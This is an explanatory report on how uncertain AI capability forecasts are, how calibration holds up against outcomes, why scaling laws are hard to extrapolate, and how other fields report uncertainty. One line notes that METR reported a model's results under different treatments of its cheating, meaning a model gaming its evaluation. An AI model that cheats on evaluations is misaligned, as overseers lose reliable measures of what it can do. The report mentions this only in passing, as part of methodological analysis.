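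Forecasts about AI are rarely independent. If ten forecasts extend the same trend and progress speeds up, most of them may miss. When the correlation between hits is 0.5, ten forecasts provide about as much information on coverage as 1.8 independent ones. If all ten always hit or miss together, well-calibrated 90% ranges would all miss at once 10% of the time.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025

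In a backtest, researchers fit a method to older data and check its predictions against newer results. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six ways of predicting the benchmark scores of leading models. All six start from either training compute or release date. Two predict the score directly, using an S-shaped curve. The other four predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a benchmark score. This measure is either PC-1, a single number that summarises results on many benchmarks, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers.

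The researchers divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table gives the root-mean-square error over six benchmarks. This is a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
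|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on agent benchmarks from release date and Elo, because Elo ratings are public for almost all leading models. They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best public scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

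Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey gives the best scores at the end of 2025. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and the human expert baseline is 1.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple scaffold | Forecast for January 2026, best public scaffold | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
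| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.13 |

The best scores should be compared with the forecasts for the best scaffolds, which were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast relied on results METR obtained with little elicitation, so part of its error may come from better scaffolds rather than better models. If we express that error as a share of 1.67, the maximum score that Pimpale and colleagues assumed, the three errors have a root mean square of about 17 points, compared with a backtest error of 9.5 points for the same method. Some of the backtest periods lasted only two months, and a backtest over such short periods is poor evidence of accuracy over the roughly ten months these forecasts covered.

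Pimpale and colleagues also gave ranges for when models would reach certain scores. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 about a year before the central estimate but within the range. However, an outcome can easily fall within a range of almost eight years, and a range that wide gives a developer little help in deciding when to have safeguards ready.

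### Forecasts by people

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which the AI Digest, an online publication, asked 421 respondents for forecasts for the end of 2025. Many respondents were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. Some added 80% ranges to their forecasts.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
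| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Average coverage across the seven questions was about 77%, close to the stated 80%. This is encouraging, but the survey tested the ranges against only seven outcomes, several of which depend on the same progress in AI. Between 111 and 149 people gave valid ranges for each question, but all the ranges for a question were tested against the same outcome, so the evidence is weaker than the number of ranges suggests. Ranges were also optional, so the people who gave them may have been more careful than the rest.

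The survey median and the trend forecast from Pimpale and colleagues were both slightly too high for SWE-bench Verified and much too low for Cybench, so the agreement between the two forecasts was not evidence of accuracy.

Forecasters did worse over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including experts in several fields and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later occurred.

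| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But faster progress in language models made all four more likely, and if one cause determined them all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. The results are good evidence that these forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, though much weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

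Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and much more carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air. Across all 38 questions that have resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than the formula. The institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour simple formulas.

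In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about METR's time horizon and reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. By May, it had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes, so the forecast allowed only about 10% more growth over the next seven months. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days, METR's figure for models since 2023, the best 80% horizon would exceed 9 hours by December.

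### Ranges stated by language models

Forecasters increasingly ask language models for predictions, and the ranges the models give can be tested in the same way. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search a collection of news articles published before the answers were known, and had to state a 90% range for each answer.

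None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest with 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error for well-calibrated ranges would be under 1 percentage point, so luck cannot explain these shortfalls. If the errors followed a bell curve, Gemini's ranges would need to be about 31% wider and DeepSeek's about 89% wider to reach 90% coverage.

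The answers ranged from fractions to very large numbers, so Qin and Andriushchenko calculated the interval score on logarithms to keep a few questions with huge answers from dominating the average. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same coverage, but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were wide and still missed about a third of the answers. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000.

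GPT-5.4's coverage also depended on the instructions, falling from 75% to 68% when the researchers did not specify a 90% level. The models gave wider ranges for questions on which their estimates were less accurate, but they did not widen them enough.

Models that state ranges that are too narrow for numbers can still be good at estimating the probability of an event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several models are already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. Newer models in *QuantSightBench* generally had better coverage than older ones from the same developer, so this problem may lessen.

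### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers often train a series of small models and extrapolate from the results to a larger one. They usually start with the pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular benchmarks are much harder to predict.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* *Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the problem to multiple-choice scoring. They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and followed the calculation from the probability of the correct answer to the final mark. The evaluation software first divides the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed answers:

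share for the correct answer = p(correct) / sum of p over the listed answers

It then marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share. A larger model may give the correct answer more probability and still get the question wrong. For example, if the correct answer's probability rises from 2% to 4% while the only alternative's rises from 1% to 5%, the correct answer's share falls from 67% to 44%.

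On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was divided by the total probability of all the answer choices, this held for only about 40%, and right-or-wrong scores correlated with compute even less. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would also need to predict how much probability the wrong answers will get.

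Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance can be predicted from the loss. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were very noisy, or improved suddenly. A prediction interval around a fitted line is of little use for those tasks, because the line itself is wrong.

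The same task can also show a different trend in another study. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend in one set of experiments and a clean one in another that used different models and answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39% therefore describes one set of experiments under the methods of the time and is not a general success rate for forecasts.

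Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) later reported more optimistic results for predicting the loss itself. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million. The predictions were accurate only after a thorough search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. The researchers saw no regular trend when they tried four settings at each size, but obtained an accurate one when they tried 256.

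Small models are especially hard to tune. About 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result for the 4-million-parameter model, compared with 28.1% for the 134-million-parameter model. Four random tries would include at least one such setting 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. If developers try only a few settings, and the same number for each model, the small model will usually look worse than it should, which exaggerates the benefit of size.

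Even with good tuning, separate samples of 128 runs gave curves that agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against using distant extrapolations to choose between two designs.

### Why ranges miss

Low coverage alone does not show whether forecasts are biased or their ranges are too narrow. If every central estimate is shifted by one standard deviation in the same direction, 90% ranges will contain about 74% of outcomes. Coverage will be about the same if the forecasts are centred correctly but the true scatter is nearly 1.5 times as large as stated. Widening the ranges fixes the second problem, but fixing the first requires changing the central estimates.

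The direction of the misses helps to show whether the ranges are too narrow or centred on the wrong value. Ranges that are too narrow produce misses on both sides, whereas a wrong centre produces them mostly on one side. Small samples also limit this check, because four independent misses will all be on the same side one time in eight even if high and low misses are equally likely.

#### Too little spread

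A well-known case concerns the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 after training over 400 language models. It predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The law also determines how a developer should divide a computing budget. The best number of parameters grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power a, where a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a.

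In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and repeated the fit. They estimated a at 0.513, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the published one. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would need 50² times as many runs, or about 600,000.

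A lead author of the original study later confirmed the cause. The fitting software had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the program stopped too early. This also happened with each bootstrap sample, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and seemed to agree closely. Stopping early also shifted the published estimate of a, which was about three standard errors below the new one. The published fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter instead of about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had used two other methods that supported the lower ratio, which they also used to train Chinchilla.

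*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a further check based on the same chart, which found an interval about 0.045 wide and a central estimate of about 0.50. This supports the original finding that parameters and training text should grow together. The narrow interval reappeared when each bootstrap fit started from the main fit's final answer, a common shortcut.

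A correct bootstrap can still leave out some of the uncertainty in a distant forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs. For each set, they looked for curves that fit the data at least as well as the standard method's curve, then extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard method did not find the best fit, but in an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. These spreads have no stated coverage, so they show that one curve is not enough but are not 95% ranges.

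More data can make coverage worse if the range leaves out real variation. *From one environment to many* (2019) proves this for experiments whose true results differ between settings. As the number of observations in one setting grows, an ordinary confidence interval from that setting shrinks, and the chance that it contains the average result across settings approaches zero. Coverage also falls in the invented example if someone uses the range for the line as a forecast for the next model. That range would contain 31% of new trial scores with 25 models, 16% with 100 and 3% with 2,500.

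#### A wrong centre

The survey forecast for AI revenue shows how an outdated starting point can shift a whole set of forecasts. The survey gave respondents a combined figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the figure supplied. The same growth from Epoch AI's estimate would have given about $22 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion, so the error came partly from the old figure and partly from unexpectedly fast growth.

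A change in how developers improve models can have the same effect. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through larger training runs. They warned that new reasoning models, which use more computation while answering, might improve faster than forecast. Resampling the older models could not have made the range reflect that possibility.

An accurate median can also hide errors that cancel out. The median survey forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced its o3 model and about 10% too high afterwards. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right, but a similar survey with more responses from either period would have looked less accurate.

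#### A changed test

Sometimes the test changes between the forecast and the outcome. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% use live data from the web. A higher score at the end of the year may therefore reflect easier tasks as well as better models. Epoch AI also raised the recorded outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review.

The RE-Bench outcome came from only five of the seven tasks. The maximum score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks and averages 1.82 over all seven. For the five tasks used, the average maximum could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. A forecast for the full benchmark could therefore miss the five-task outcome even if it was right about the models.

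Survey respondents saw a FrontierMath score of about 24% for o3, which came from OpenAI's own evaluation. The final result came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for the same model was 18.7%. A forecaster who started from OpenAI's figure and correctly predicted the gain in ability could therefore have been about 5 points too high.

A forecast can also become impossible to score if a company drops the measure it depends on. The median respondent in the survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from medium to high, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

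## How to report the different kinds of uncertainty

Once forecasters have worked out the components of their uncertainty, they must decide which to report and in what form. Organisations in other fields have written rules for this, and they divide uncertainty in different ways.

| Field | What reports keep apart | What they merge |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement science | Each source of error, with the method used to estimate it | All sources, in one final standard deviation |
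| Climate assessment | The probability of an outcome and the quality of the evidence | Chance and lack of knowledge, in the probability |
| US intelligence | The likelihood of an event and confidence in the basis for that judgement | Chance and lack of knowledge, in the likelihood |
| Earthquake and nuclear risk | Chance and lack of knowledge | Different gaps in knowledge, in the spread between curves |
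| Food safety | Sources with a number and sources without one | All sources with a number |

### Listing the sources and adding them up

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide by a joint committee of international standards bodies, gives rules for stating how uncertain a measurement is. The guide, usually called the GUM, grew out of the International Committee for Weights and Measures' recognition in 1977 that laboratories had no agreed way of doing this. A detailed report under these rules lists every source of uncertainty and how its size was estimated. The estimate is called a Type A evaluation if it uses statistics from repeated observations, and a Type B evaluation if it uses other information, such as a handbook value or an expert's judgement.

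Both methods produce a standard deviation. The forecaster adds the variances, adjusting for sources that vary together. In the invented example, the underlying success rate of a new model with an average test score had a variance of 41.6 and a 95% range of ±13.3 points. Suppose someone who knows the trial's grader thinks it may mark models up to 3 points too high or too low, with every value in between equally likely. This judgement has a variance of 3²/3, or 3. Adding it gives a total variance of 44.6 and widens the range to about ±13.8 points.

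Type A and Type B are ways of estimating uncertainty, and either can apply to random or systematic error. JCGM warns against equating Type A with random error and Type B with systematic error. An error can also be random in one use and systematic in another. The choice of a benchmark's questions introduces random error for the people who write the benchmark. Once the questions are fixed, that error can shift every model's score in the same direction.

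The GUM also requires the reporter to state the multiplier used to compute a range, so that readers can recover the standard deviation and use it in their own calculations. Readers can't do this with the error bars on the Epoch Capabilities Index because their coverage isn't stated.

A vague definition of the quantity being measured is a source of uncertainty. A laboratory must specify the temperature and air pressure to give the length of a steel bar to the nearest micrometre, but not to the nearest millimetre. Similarly, reporting an AI agent's success rate to the nearest percentage point means little unless the evaluators specify the scaffold and the token limit.

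JCGM gives another example. A laboratory could compare a voltage standard with an agreed reference to within 2 parts in 100 million, but the standard's value in volts was 20 times less certain because the reference's own value in volts was uncertain. Evaluators can likewise rank two models quite precisely on the same questions but know much less about how much real work either model could do.

The total uncertainty cannot include an effect that nobody has recognised. The GUM also excludes blunders in recording or analysing data, so a range that followed it perfectly would not have covered METR's mistake in curve fitting.

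### Probability and the quality of the evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales to report uncertainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines likelihood as a probability and confidence as a judgement about the evidence. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not correspond to any percentage.

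US intelligence agencies also separate confidence from likelihood. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the agencies, forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Its likelihood scale uses many of the same words as the IPCC's but gives them different probabilities.

| IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% |
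| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% |

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the probability that AI models gave novices any benefit was 85.5%, and the probability that they at least doubled success was about 13%. A benefit is therefore "likely" on the IPCC scale but "very likely" on the intelligence scale, and a doubling is "unlikely" on the first but "very unlikely" on the second. A reader who knows only one scale would misread a report that used the other, so the number should always accompany the word. Mastrandrea and colleagues, who wrote the IPCC guidance, prefer a probability range or a full distribution to a word when there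 is enough information.

Their guidance also matches the form of a statement to what is known. If the processes behind a quantity are poorly understood, authors should describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. If they know the direction of an effect but not its size, they can add a level of confidence. They should give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high or very high. By this standard, the trial might support a probability for similar novices using models from the summer of 2025, but a forecast of how much current models help real attackers would only describe the evidence and perhaps give the direction of the effect.

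When a finding depends on a condition, authors should rate the condition and its consequence separately, because the consequence may be well established even when the condition is doubtful. Forecasts of harm from AI often have this form. For example, it may be almost certain that a model with a particular skill would help attackers but very uncertain whether the next model will have that skill, and a single rating would hide this difference.

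#### Trouble with confidence levels

Both systems have critics. Janzwood points out in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC has not updated its framework since 2010, even though critics found that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. According to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, confidence ratings often rest on expert judgement that others cannot replicate.

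The criticism from within US intelligence is harsher. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019 and released by ODNI five years later, argues that years of revised guidance had failed to establish what a confidence level means. Agencies disagreed about the criteria, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. In the paper's invented example, an analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", because poor evidence gives no grounds for near certainty.

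A sound probability already takes the quality of the evidence into account. If an analyst lowers a probability from 95% to 80% because the sources are weak, and then adds "low confidence" for the same reason, the reader may discount the forecast twice. A confidence rating is useful only if it gives the reader other information, such as how far the probability might move when better evidence arrives. For example, a 50% forecast on a question that a week of testing would settle could soon move close to 0% or 100%, while more evidence would barely change a 50% forecast for the toss of a fair coin.

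Two other ODNI requirements avoid this problem. Analysts should name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or an assumption that fills a gap, and the signs that would change their judgement. They should also explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. This gives readers more to act on than the word "moderate" does.

### Saying what has no number

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks such as contaminants and pesticide residues. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out EFSA's method for analysing uncertainty. Every EFSA panel and unit first tried the method on at least one assessment during a trial year. EFSA decided that all types of assessment needed an uncertainty analysis, although some people had suggested during the trial that certain types did not.

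EFSA considers it neither necessary nor possible for assessors to put a separate number on each source of uncertainty, so it asks them to estimate the combined effect of as many sources as they can. Unless a law or the decision-maker prescribes another form, EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* calls for a two-part conclusion. The first part gives the combined effect of the uncertainties that assessors quantified, and the second describes the ones they did not. Presenting both together shows readers that the range does not cover every uncertainty.

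For AI forecasts, this second part may matter more than the first. METR's published intervals, for example, leave out several large sources of error. Readers who look only at the chart won't see these sources if they are listed in an appendix.

### A family of curves

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know how often the ground at the site will shake harder than the plant can stand. A hazard curve gives the yearly chance of exceeding each level of shaking. Whether strong shaking occurs in a given year would be a matter of chance even if seismologists knew the correct curve. They don't, so they calculate many curves, one for each plausible set of assumptions about faults, earthquake rates and how shaking spreads.

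*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis et al., 1997) made this separation central to its method, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson et al., 2018) updated the guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Each hazard curve describes chance, and the spread between curves describes lack of knowledge. Many studies publish the mean curve, the median and several percentiles (Douglas, Ulrich et al., *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*).

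#### The nested simulation

A forecaster can produce such a family of curves with one simulation inside another. In the invented example, the question might be how likely a new model with an average test score is to have an underlying success rate above some level. The steps are:

1. In the outer loop, draw a position for the fitted line and a size for the scatter around it, from the values that the data on 25 models leave plausible. If several trend shapes are plausible, draw a shape too.
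2. In the inner loop, keep those values fixed and draw thousands of new models at random distances from the line.
3. Record the share of these models that exceed each success rate from 0% to 100%. This gives one curve.
4. Return to the outer loop, draw new values and repeat, perhaps 1,000 times.
5. Average the curves to get the total probability, and use their spread to show how uncertain that probability is.

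The inner loop needs enough draws to keep sampling noise small, because this noise widens the spread between curves and would look like lack of knowledge. If the true chance is 5.5%, the estimate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points with 100 inner draws and 0.2 points with 10,000.

Suppose a company wants to know the chance that the new model's success rate is above 60%. At the central estimates, the line predicts a rate of 50%, and actual rates vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points because of real differences between models and error in the proxy test. The table shows how the chance changes when one of these values moves to either end of its 95% range.

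| Values drawn in the outer loop | Chance of a success rate above 60% |
|---|---|
| Central estimates | 5.5% |
| Line 3.3 points lower | 1.7% |
| Line 3.3 points higher | 14% |
| Scatter of 3.7 points | 0.4% |
| Scatter of 10.0 points | 16% |

If both values vary, the chance has a 95% range of roughly 0.3% to 20% and a mean of about 7%. The mean is higher than 5.5% because curves with a wide scatter raise it more than curves with a narrow scatter lower it. A single-loop simulation that drew every value afresh for each model would also give about 7%, but it would not show how uncertain this figure is when it is based on 25 models.

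Different trend shapes can divide the predictions into separate groups. For a model that scores 30 points above average on the proxy test, a straight line predicts a success rate of about 72%. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the relation bends and the right prediction is 52%. Allowing for scatter and error in the line, the chance that the success rate exceeds 60% is about 93% if the line is straight and 16% if it bends. The weighted average is 85%, which is not the chance under either shape. A report should give all three chances and the 10% weight, since the weight is a judgement that readers may not share.

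#### The split depends on the model

In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Research Council panel reviewed Budnitz and colleagues' method and found the separation of chance from lack of knowledge less objective than it looks. One seismologist can treat earthquakes in the eastern United States as random events spread evenly over a region, so that most of the uncertainty counts as chance. Another can model an uncertain number of faults with unknown positions and sizes, so that much of the same uncertainty counts as lack of knowledge. The two approaches give about the same mean hazard, but the percentile curves are much further apart in the second.

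The invented example shows the same effect if half of the remaining variation of 34 comes from differences between developers. A forecaster who ignores developers includes this variation in the inner loop and gets a 5.5% chance of a success rate above 60%. Another forecaster draws the developer's unknown effect in the outer loop and gets a chance of about 10% if the developer is one standard deviation better than average and 0.1% if it is one standard deviation worse. The two forecasters have the same data and the same overall probability, but their families of curves look very different.

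Rules such as "act if the 95th-percentile curve exceeds the limit" therefore depend partly on how the modeller chose to describe the problem. A report that uses percentile curves should list what varied in the outer loop and what in the inner loop.

### How AI evaluators report uncertainty

Evaluations of AI systems follow no common convention for reporting uncertainty, and many don't report it. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of bias in hiring software. Of 28 reported sets of results, 21 (75%) were single numbers with no measure of variation. Four gave such a measure for every result, and three for only some. None of the studies formally estimated uncertainty from lack of knowledge. The review covers only hiring, and its studies date from 2018 to 2022, so it is weak evidence about evaluations of the newest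 models. But Bean and colleagues found a similar lack of uncertainty estimates in their review of benchmarks, so the omission seems widespread.

More recent documents each have part of what the other fields require:

- METR publishes a 95% interval for each time horizon and has estimated the effects of several errors outside it. This is close to EFSA's two-part conclusion, except that the second part is in a separate note. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a result for each way of treating cheating, so readers could see how much depended on the definition of success.
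- Epoch AI gives error bars for its index but no coverage.
- Hong and colleagues gave credible intervals for uplift and described in words how their novices differed from attackers.
- Reflection AI's one-word rating of Beam's biological risk, "Limited", merges the model's capability with a comparison to other open models.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* deals with the gap between benchmarks and real-world performance through a written warning.

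Wilson and colleagues propose a standard format, the AI Risk Report Card. It describes the activity and the possible harm, then rates the severity, the uncertainty due to chance, the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge and the overall risk. They filled in a card for GritLM, a language model that ranked equally qualified Black and white men for jobs. They measured harm by dividing the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher, so 1 means equal treatment.

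The average ratio was 0.763 (95% confidence interval 0.759 to 0.768), but the ratio in individual hiring scenarios ranged from 0.042 to 1. The card labels the uncertainty due to chance "Minimal Variability", which is true of the average but not of the next job opening. An employer who saw only this label could wrongly expect the ratio for the next opening to be close to the average, just as a reader could mistake the band around a trend line for a forecast of the next model. The card does give the full range of ratios, but under severity.

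The card is more useful on the definition of harm. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory, and by that rule 55% of the scenarios were harmful. With a threshold of 0.666, which Wilson and colleagues derived from a test of statistical significance, the figure was 21%. Sampling error was about 1 percentage point in each case, so the choice of threshold affected the result far more than sampling error did. Wilson and colleagues combine the two results into a range of about 20% to 57% and attribute its width to lack of knowledge. Reporting each result with its threshold would be clearer, because collecting more data on GritLM would not settle which ratio should count as discrimination.

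They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the card helps readers.

### The invented example as a report

A report on the invented example can use several of these conventions. It would begin with the quantity and the population: "These are forecasts for a new model that has an average score on the 280-question test and comes from the same population as the 25 models used to fit the line." It would then give the ranges and explain what each one covers.

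| Quantity | Estimate | 95% range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate of all such models | 50% | 47% to 53% | Error in the fitted line |
| Underlying success rate of the new model | 50% | 37% to 63% | The same, plus real differences between models and error in the cheap test |
| Score in the new model's next 100-task trial | 50% | 33% to 67% | The same, plus luck in the tasks and answers |

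The middle row is the main result for most users, because it describes what the model would do over many tasks. Readers who want to check the forecast need the last row.

The assumptions come next. They are that the relation between test and trial scores is a straight line, with models scattered around it in roughly a bell curve; that each model had its own random draw of independent questions and tasks; and that the new model has the same scaffold, resource limits and grader as the others. The estimate of the scatter is based on 25 models with one trial each, so the standard deviation of the real differences could be from about 3 to 10 points.

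The report must then state what the ranges leave out:

- They do not allow for leaked questions, wrong answer keys or a bias in the grader.
- They do not apply to models that score far above the 25 in the data, for which the shape of the trend is unknown.
- They concern success on the trial's tasks. Nobody has measured how well the trial predicts useful work in a company, or how much a model with this success rate would help an attacker, so the report gives no probability of harm.

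A reader deciding whether to pay for more evidence also needs to know what would narrow each range.

| Range | Further evidence | New width |
|---|---|---|
| Average of such models, ±3.3 points | 100 models instead of 25 | ±1.6 points |
| New model's success rate, ±13.3 points | 100 models instead of 25 | ±12.5 points |
| New model's success rate, ±13.3 points | A predictor that explains half of the remaining variation | about ±10 points |
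| New model's success rate, ±13.3 points | A 100-task trial of the new model, combined with the forecast | about ±8 points |
| Next trial score, ±16.9 points | 400 tasks instead of 100 in each trial | ±14.2 points |

Finally, the forecaster should state in the report what results would show that it was wrong, as ODNI asks of intelligence analysts. If three or more of the next ten average-scoring models had trial scores outside 33% to 67%, the forecaster should suspect that the line or the estimate of scatter is wrong. If the 95% ranges were sound and the results were independent, there would be only about a 1% chance of three or more scores falling outside the range. A later edition should list earlier ranges next to the outcomes and explain any change in method.

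All of this fits on one page and can be summarized in two sentences: "We expect this model to succeed at about 50% of the trial's tasks, with a 95% range of 37% to 63%. To calculate the range, we assumed that the model resembles the 25 we tested, and the range does not cover harm."

### When the total probability is enough

Some decisions don't require this detail. A person betting on a coin toss should accept the same odds before the toss, when the result is a matter of chance, as after it, when the coin has landed but nobody has looked. The National Academies panel uses this example to argue that decision-makers often need only the mean hazard. If no important new information will arrive during the life of a project, only the mean should count. A company that must decide today, and cannot test the model first, can use the 7% chance of a success rate above 60%.

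The kind of uncertainty matters when the decision-maker can wait and measure. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that releasing a model will cause $100 million of harm. Safeguards that would prevent the harm cost $8 million, and a further test, including the delay, costs $2 million. In one case, the 10% is pure chance, and the test can't reveal anything about it. In the other, there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous skill that would certainly lead to the harm, and the test always detects the skill.

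| Choice | Expected cost if the 10% is chance | Expected cost if the 10% is an unknown skill |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | $10 million | $10 million |
| Add safeguards now | $8 million | $8 million |
| Test first, then decide | $10 million | $2.8 million |

The developer should add the safeguards now if the 10% reflects pure chance, but should test first if it reflects uncertainty about whether the model has the skill, since it will then need the safeguards only one time in ten. The developer could not decide which to do from a report that gave only the 10%.

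Waiting for the test result is less useful if the test can miss the skill, because some dangerous models will then be released without safeguards. In this example, testing first is still the best choice as long as the test misses fewer than about 57% of models with the skill. If it misses more, the developer should add the safeguards immediately. The report should also include the probability of a miss, since it is hard to know when elicitation may be poor.

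Shared causes of failure also affect decisions. Suppose ten companies each face a 10% chance of a serious failure from the same AI model. If the failures are independent, there is a 65% chance of at least one, but the chance that all ten companies fail is one in ten billion. If the failures all depend on one unknown flaw, there is a 10% chance that all ten companies fail. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but an insurer would need far larger reserves in the second.

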